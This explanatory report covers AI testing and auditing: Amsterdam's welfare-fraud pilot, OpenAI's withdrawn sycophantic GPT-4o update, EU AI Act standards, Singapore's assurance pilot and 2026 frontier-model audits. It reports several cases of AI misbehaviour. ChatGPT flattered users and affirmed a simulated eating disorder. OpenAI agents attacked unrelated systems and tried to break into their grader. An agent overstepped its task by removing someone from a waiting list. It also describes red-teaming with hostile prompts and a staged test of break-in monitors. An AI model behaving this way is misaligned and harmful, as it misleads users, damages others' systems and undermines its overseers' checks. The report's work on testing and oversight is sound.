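As an audit step, the pilot had a method, new data and a person with the authority to stop it, but its threshold for stopping was less satisfactory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty", a standard that no sample can meet. The city could have set a measurable limit in advance, such as stopping if any group's false positive share was more than 1.25 times another's, and specified how many applications it needed to measure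 this.

### Did the safeguards work, or should the city never have started?

One reading is that the process worked. The city found bias in the first version before it could harm anyone, tested the corrected version on a limited number of applicants, and stopped when the results were poor. It also let journalists examine its failure. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias.

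De Zwart draws the opposite conclusion. He told the journalists that the city had used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks it is illegitimate to judge people by predictions from data about past behaviour. Amnesty International and some benefit recipients also oppose using AI for such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow it under strict conditions.

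Dutch law gives this view some support. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. A more accurate or less biased model would not necessarily have fixed that. But the ruling covered only SyRI's legislation and did not ban all fraud detection by algorithm.

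The pilot's results are weaker evidence for rejecting such systems outright than they may seem, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this decision also had biased results. A draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposes adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. Random checks would also provide the data that Smart Check lacked, on people whom nobody had suspected, but they would subject more innocent people to investigation.

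The Participation Council's argument about proportionality is stronger because it does not depend on how the pilot turned out. The city had the relevant facts in March 2022, including the small share of fraudulent applications, the intrusiveness of the investigations and the projected savings. It could have presented these and the recipients' objections to the elected council and asked for a vote before spending more money. Councillors might still have approved the project, but they would have decided before the pilot exposed anyone to the model.

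De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who qualify for benefits but have not applied. It would still process personal data, so the privacy objection would remain, but a false positive might mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

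## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, because its benchmark results and user ratings looked good, although some of the company's testers had doubts about it. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. A chatbot has no single accuracy score, so this section uses "accuracy" more broadly to mean benchmark results and user ratings.

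One user jokingly pitched a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to problems it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

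### What the release checks showed

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the whole release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and added details in a New York Times article, reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

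| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users, compared with the existing version | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
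| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were studying related problems. But nobody had turned the principle into a release test. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

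The two sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning.

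OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

### How user ratings can reward flattery

In the last part of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts and several reward signals score them. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

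OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change could matter. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan and the model can reply honestly or with flattery.

| Reply | Primary score | User-rating score | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

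With the first set of weights, training rewards the honest reply more. Moving ten percentage points of weight to user ratings makes the flattering reply earn more overall, even though the primary signal still scores the honest reply higher. Users also tend to rate a reply soon after reading it, before they could find out whether the café would lose money. A thumbs-up is a proxy for good advice, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital algorithm.

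The A/B test could not correct this mistake because it also measured approval, and a model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on such a test. OpenAI's engineers had also made many versions of the update, and the version that stood out was the one users preferred, so the selection favoured flattery a second time.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good.

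OpenAI published a sycophancy test in August 2025 in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

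This is a large improvement, but the card does not report how common sycophantic replies had been or what score would have stopped the launch. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the final test, part of the gain could come from the model learning that grader's scoring patterns.

Later system cards concentrate on harms related to sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance, following work with more than 170 mental health experts. In August 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-5.6*, the card for ChatGPT's new default models. It has sections on mental health and hallucinations but none on sycophancy. A test of emotional reliance is a poor substitute for a test of sycophancy, because a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent.

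The August 2026 launch involved another conflict between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two new models, broke OpenAI's safety policy, up from 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI launched it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and promised to keep monitoring.

That decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, the new model still did better than the version from May, and this time the live trial measured harmful replies as well as popularity. But live trials are bad at detecting rare problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 70 such people.

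OpenAI can use a behavioural test to stop a model when it considers the risk serious enough. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that the model had to undergo before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. These evaluations were part of tighter controls on the model, which had dangerous hacking abilities.

Anthropic reports on sycophancy more directly, although developers generally publish little about such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model. It also reports that the opposite fault, "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging or moralising, had become slightly more common. One section of the card presents informal impressions from staff and others who tried the model.

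### How researchers measure sycophancy

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three established tests on three small open models. The table shows the range of scores for the finished models.

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Dropping a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objects | 43–68% |
| Perez | Siding with the opinion the user has just expressed, where 50% is neutral | 92–94% |
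| ELEPHANT | Validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting doubtful assumptions when giving personal advice | 74–87% |

The tests measure different things, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. A high ELEPHANT score is not always a fault, since a grieving person may need some validation. The test therefore scores replies written by people the same way, to provide a baseline.

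Yang and colleagues also repeated the tests after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which teaches models to favor better replies over worse ones. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

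This is evidence against blaming user preferences for sycophancy in general. It does not refute OpenAI's explanation of why one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than the previous one. The models in the study were also far smaller than ChatGPT's, and many of their example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training.

The tests also need checking. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies two confounds in SycEval's templates, although the models tested still gave way to objections of every strength. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in the chat window and some through the API, the connection that other software uses. Results in the chat window differed greatly from those through the API, which most automated testing uses. In the chat window, GPT-5 was less sycophantic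 and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o, but it still behaved badly fairly often.

Developers may also cause the problem by trying to make a chatbot pleasant. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI had intended its April update to improve GPT-4o's personality.

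### Harms and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after the chatbot discouraged him from telling his family about his plans. His parents sued, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the case was heading for a jury.

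The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can explain few of these cases. Raine had already started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. But the version OpenAI restored after users complained was also sycophantic, though less obviously. OpenAI kept it because going back to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

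Fifty cases among hundreds of millions of users also cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. Experiments give better evidence of milder harms. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic models misled novices solving problems, made people's attitudes more extreme, and increased their overconfidence.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. Florida had sued in June, and four more people filed private suits on the same day as the eight states. An A/B test would count some of the behaviour described in these complaints, such as users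 returning every day, as a success.

### Should testers be able to stop a release?

The testers' warning in April 2025 had no threshold for triggering action and no named person responsible for resolving it, and it could not delay the launch. The A/B results were easier to act on because they were numbers, even though the tests measured the wrong thing.

There is a good case against simply giving testers a veto. A tester who says a model feels "slightly off" may only prefer the old style, and users did prefer the new one. Suppose five testers each object independently to 10% of harmless updates. If any one of them could block a release, the company would block 41% of its harmless updates (1 − 0.9⁵), and users would wait longer for real improvements. If blocking a release took three objections, the company would block only about 1%. Testers who talk to each other are not independent, so the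 real figure with three objections would probably be higher.

Under a better rule, three objections would trigger a short delay and a test. Testers could read 100 pairs of replies, one from the current model and one from the update, without knowing which was which, and mark the more flattering reply in each pair. If the two models were equally flattering, the update would get 60 or more marks only about 3% of the time. If it got 60 or more, a named manager would have to hold the release until the engineers had fixed the problem. This might take a few days, which is not long for a company that had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

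The testers should compare each update with a fixed older version as well as the previous one, since comparing it only with the previous one would miss a gradual increase in flattery. They should also record needlessly cold replies, because some users complained that GPT-5 was too cold.

The manager who can lift the hold should not be responsible for growth. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Someone with that target would find it hard to delay an update that brought people back every day.

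## EU standards and Singapore's pilot: turning rules into tests

The EU's AI Act gives some other developers less choice over testing than OpenAI had when it decided which tests ChatGPT had to pass before a release. The Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, applies its strictest testing duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims. These duties are broad, and standards bodies are still turning them into technical requirements. Singapore instead began by pairing organisations that had built generative AI applications with specialist testers and recording how they worked.

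### From an article of law to a test report

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to examine their data for biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take steps to reduce any biases they find.

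Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a provider of software that ranks job applicants to look for bias, but it sets no measure or limit, so the provider would turn to a harmonised standard. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it meets those duties.

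The provider must also keep a technical file for ten years. The file must describe the test data and the metrics, including any for discriminatory effects, and contain test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. If the provider does this properly, a bad result for one group will not be hidden in an average.

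For hiring software and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider checks all of this itself and signs a declaration that the system complies. Biometric systems may need approval from an outside body if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that product law already requires. National authorities can demand the file later and impose fines, but nobody independent has to read it before the hiring software goes on sale. New York City requires an independent audit, but the audit only has to cover a few ratios.

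### One finished standard and a postponement

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, largely because companies would otherwise have had to comply without them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of standalone high-risk systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same.

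On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This appears to be the first harmonised standard under the Act. If so, the standards on data, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity, which CEN and CENELEC have been writing separately, had not yet been listed.

Quality management concerns how a company organises its work. For example, Article 17 of the Act requires written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, including how often to test. A provider of hiring software could have excellent procedures for bias testing and still not know how large a gap between groups it may accept.

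The people writing the remaining standards may settle some of these questions, and many of these writers work for companies that the rules will bind. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are written (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Even a very good standard could hardly set one acceptable error rate for both exam marking and border control, so it will more likely set out how providers should choose a metric and justify a limit.

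### The US framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "measure" is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. In an accompanying playbook, NIST suggests several fairness metrics, along with custom ones that developers design with affected communities, but sets no pass marks. Ojewale and colleagues called the framework's guidance on specific evaluation techniques "fairly broad".

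NIST has since moved closer to actual tests. It added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and an outline for a possible testing standard in 2025. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. These documents are voluntary too, so a US company breaks no federal law by ignoring them.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations with generative AI applications and the 16 testing firms that worked with them. The 17 included banks, a hospital and an airport operator. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for customers or the public.

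An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the large language model (LLM) inside it. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred test cases.

The organisers did not ask to see the results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. It also means nobody can learn from the pilot how many of the 17 applications failed, or whether their owners fixed them.

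### Choosing what to test

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. The pilot's chart of these choices lists inaccuracy for 15 of the 17 applications, unfair bias for five and security for three. Inaccuracy here includes incomplete and inconsistent answers. So even with specialist testers available, most companies thought of accuracy first. This was often reasonable, because many of the applications summarised documents for staff, and a wrong fact in a summary is a more obvious danger than discrimination.

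Some pairs began with a long list of possible risks and narrowed it down. Others began by asking what the organisation and the people affected cared about. The AI Verify Foundation found the second method faster, but a company that uses it may have to justify its choices later, for example to a regulator.

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose tool scores applicants' answers to three interview questions, chose bias as one of the risks to test. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes the tests but gives no results. The tester, Fairly AI, invented applicants of different sexes and races and gave them identical answers. It then calculated impact ratios, as New York's law requires, and set the pass mark at 0.8. It also checked that the questions did not ask about age and that good answers scored above the average.

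Because only sex and race differ in this test, an employer couldn't argue that a gap reflects the quality of the answers, as it could with real applicants. That makes a threshold of 0.8 far too lenient. If the tool passed 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio would be 0.84 and the tool would pass the test, even though it had turned down eight women in every 100 because of their sex. A better rule would fail the tool for any gap that persisted when the tester repeated the runs.

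The method also cannot detect whether a tool marks down ways of speaking that are more common in one group, because all the invented applicants use the same words. A tester would need real applicants' answers to check for this.

### Making realistic test data

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Ready-made benchmarks were little help because they contain no questions about a particular company's documents, and only five applications were tested with one.

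Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in and shops. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes two very different sets of test data. One consisted of about 27,000 hostile prompts that PRISM Eval, a French firm, sent the chatbot to try to draw out six kinds of harmful content. An automated judge scored each reply from -2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

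Guardrails AI, an American firm, simulated ordinary travellers instead. It used the airport's own information to generate about 100 conversations on each topic, then checked them for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. Testing for refusals was a good idea, because a chatbot that refuses every question would pass every test for harmful content.

The airport has not published any failure rates. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport manager says the simulations helped identify cases the airport had overlooked or tested too little. This is a customer's quote on a vendor's website, but the testers did change their priorities halfway through after seeing recurring patterns, which suggests they learned from the testing.

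A test of a hundred conversations can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the fault occurs | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
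| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In the pilot's main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The table shows that the chance of catching it with that many prompts is 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts, so a company that relied on the lower figure could be badly overconfident.

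### Looking inside the application

Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracted the key facts into a summary, and recommended when each patient should have another examination. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf quality measure but was unsure whether the scores matched expert judgment. Such a measure may give every fact the same weight, but a doctor would reject a summary that got the number of polyps wrong.

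AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how the tester, SoftServe, broke the task into parts. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, for which experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendation. SoftServe compared eight facts extracted by the application with the experts' answers, and compared the recommendations separately. It also wrote the medical guidelines as code to check whether a recommendation followed from the extracted facts.

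The main finding was that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Under the 2020 US guidelines, for example, a patient with six small adenomas, a type of polyp, should return in three years, and so should a patient with any adenoma of 10 mm or more. Suppose a patient has six adenomas and the application reads a 12 mm one as 8 mm. It still recommends three years, because six adenomas are enough on their own. If it makes the same mistake with a patient who has only that one adenoma, it will recommend seven to ten years, and a dangerous growth could go unnoticed for much longer.

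The first patient's case would pass a test of the final recommendation alone, but checking the facts reveals the fault before a patient like the second one arrives. Checking the facts also let SoftServe make the comparison with simple code instead of another LLM.

The case study's other finding is less convincing. It concludes that extracting the facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once, but it describes the facts extracted one at a time as the answer key. If that description is right, the comparison is circular because the one-at-a-time method was scored against its own output.

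The sample was also too small for the hospital's plan. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The hospital would need about 1,000 reports without a mistake to lower that limit to 0.3%. SoftServe suggested validating 1,000 examples.

### Using models as judges

People cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so most testers in the pilot had an LLM score at least some of the output. They also used human reviewers in most cases, often to check the automated scores. At the airport, Guardrails AI adjusted its three automated judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched what the airport wanted. One judge split each reply into claims and checked whether the airport's information supported them. This catches invented facts, but the judge will approve a wrong answer if the information it matches is out of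 date.

A fairly good judge can still give a misleading total. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, and that the judge catches 18 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 good ones. It reports a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If people check a sample of the replies, they can estimate the judge's recall and false positive rate and correct the total:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%.

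Testers also need to agree on what the judge is measuring. The AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports a reply or only that it does not contradict the reply. If the chatbot says a lounge has showers but the airport's information does not mention them, the reply is faithful only in the second sense. The foundation recommends having a subject expert approve each metric, though many organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time this takes.

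### The guidance that followed

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published after the pilot and a public consultation, is a voluntary guide to testing applications for five risks before release: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The consultation draft did not include bias.

IMDA declined to set one pass mark for every application, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers customers' general questions. It tells companies to set their own thresholds before testing, so that they cannot change them to fit the results. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, it recommends accepting no failures on a benchmark. For other tests, a company can compare the application with the people it replaces, a competitor or an earlier version.

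Companies may still change a threshold after seeing the results if they can justify it. That is sensible when a new safeguard has made a fault less harmful, but a company under pressure to launch could easily use it to relax a threshold its system failed to meet. Someone outside the product team should have to approve the change.

One example in the guide is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, so an application could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass. IMDA adds that one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the total score.

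In October 2026 IMDA released another kit, for agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), testers check whether an agent got the right result, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. This extends the hospital's lesson to systems that can cause harm while reaching a correct result. For example, an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class removed someone else from the waiting list.

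IMDA also announced the first five accredited testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot. Accreditation covers a firm's competence, record and finances. It should help companies avoid incompetent testers, but it does not set the results their applications need. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 new pairings in the programme, including ones for two recruitment tools and a chatbot for children.

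### Should the rules name the test?

One good reason to keep laws and frameworks general is that technology changes quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. If the proposal had prescribed metrics for classifiers, many would have been useless for chatbots, whereas a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy still works for both.

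A specific rule can also be wrong. IMDA suggests that a regulation might require 95% accuracy in fraud detection. If only 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything would be 99% accurate and pass. The four-fifths rule caused a similar problem when auditors applied it to a deepfake detector.

A general rule leaves someone to choose the test, and under the AI Act this is often the company that wants to sell the system. It has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. This also hurts companies that want to test properly, because they cannot tell how much testing is enough, and a competitor that does less can claim to comply with the same rule.

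The auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed were already asking for more detail. The team's catalogue, finished in 2023, lists around 190 tools for setting and managing standards, including 75 statements of principles. Only 8% of the roughly 190 included any code or data. The catalogue also lists around 120 tools for measuring performance, but only two for communicating audit results and about 14 for advocacy, such as helping people organise against a harmful system. Singapore has since produced much better instructions for testing, but confidential results do little to help outsiders act on the findings.

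One interviewee at a large technology company proposed dividing guidance into "must, could, should". The law would set a minimum that everyone must meet, more precise guidance would describe feasible ways to comply, and the most ambitious companies could go further. The AI Act and its standards have roughly this structure, but the standards are late and may prove too general because they have to cover every high-risk use.

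Precise tests fit better in rules for a single use case. A standard for hiring software, for instance, could set a minimum number of applicants and require providers to record, before the test, what gap between groups is acceptable. Regulators could revise it every two years without amending the law. Writing such standards for every use would be slow and expensive, so the first ones should cover systems that can deprive people of a job or a benefit, or harm their health. For lower-risk uses, a general framework and a threshold the company sets in advance are probably enough.

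## Independent audits of the most capable models in 2026

In 2026 the White House and the head of Anthropic called for outsiders to audit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and three US states passed laws on such audits. Most of these measures leave others to decide the tests and pass marks, as older frameworks did.

The calls followed several incidents with AI agents. In the worst, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them.

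### The accord and Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, and that outsiders should be able to confirm this. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this at once.

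On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
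- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The voluntary accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

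Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but Mascellino mentions no such definitions either when describing the two-page document. For now, a company could satisfy the third layer by hiring almost anyone. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so more detail may follow.

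### Laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the measures, which all three states enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it annually.

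California passed two complementary laws on AI audits. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Virginia's HB 797 only asks a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

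The table compares the answers that these accounts of the measures give to an auditor's basic questions.

| Measure | Who may audit | What they may see | What they check | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications | Not mentioned | Whether the company's controls work | Not mentioned; reports go to the board committee |
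| Anthropic's commitment | Evaluators chosen by Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Safety practices, the company's own commitments, and training | The evaluators' findings, after redaction |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | The law sets access rules | Safety protocols and compliance with the law | The law sets publication rules |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors only | Left to the standards | Left to the standards | Not mentioned |
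| Virginia HB 797 | Possibly licensed auditors, if a later law creates them | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

None of these accounts includes a pass mark. Anthropic's evaluators will check the company against its own commitments, and an Illinois auditor may have to do something similar if the main criterion is the developer's own framework. Such an audit can reveal broken promises, but a company that promises very little will find it easy to pass.

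### Turning one clause of the accord into a test

Under the accord, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, and the external auditor is to assess whether the controls against this work. An auditor could test these controls by staging break-ins in a sealed copy of the company's systems. The auditor would run 300 sessions in which an agent tries to reach a computer it has no permission to use, mixed in with thousands of ordinary sessions. The company's monitoring team would not know which were which.

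If the monitoring missed more than three of the 300 break-ins, the company would keep its agents off the internet until the head of security fixed the fault and the board committee approved the repair. A monitor that misses 5% of break-ins on average would almost never pass this test. One that misses 2% would pass about 15% of the time, so a company that runs millions of sessions might want a larger test. The auditor would also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags every session would catch all 300 break-ins.

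The method is limited because auditors can stage only the kinds of break-in that somebody has thought of. But it produces a result that a board can act on and outsiders can dispute.

### How much access evaluators have had

Most of the audits of the most capable models published so far come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its level of access has varied widely.

| Access | Example | What it can support |
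|---|---|---|
| The released model only | DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025, with no company involvement | Findings about what the model can do, but not about the company's controls |
| A short test before release, plus answers from the company | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | A preliminary view that depends heavily on the company's information |
| Internal models and non-public evidence from several companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Conclusions about the risks from agents used inside those companies |
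| Internal data and interviews over several weeks | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | An independent estimate of something that only the company can observe |
| An ongoing place inside the company | Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Checks on whether the company does what it promised, as it happens |

METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, with access to the model's visible reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An auditor can notice in ten days that a model is much more capable than its predecessor, but can hardly check 212 scores. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

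The exercise with four companies had better terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could deliberately cause serious harm, looking separately at their means, motives and opportunities. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control, according to a METR thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

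### What METR found at Anthropic

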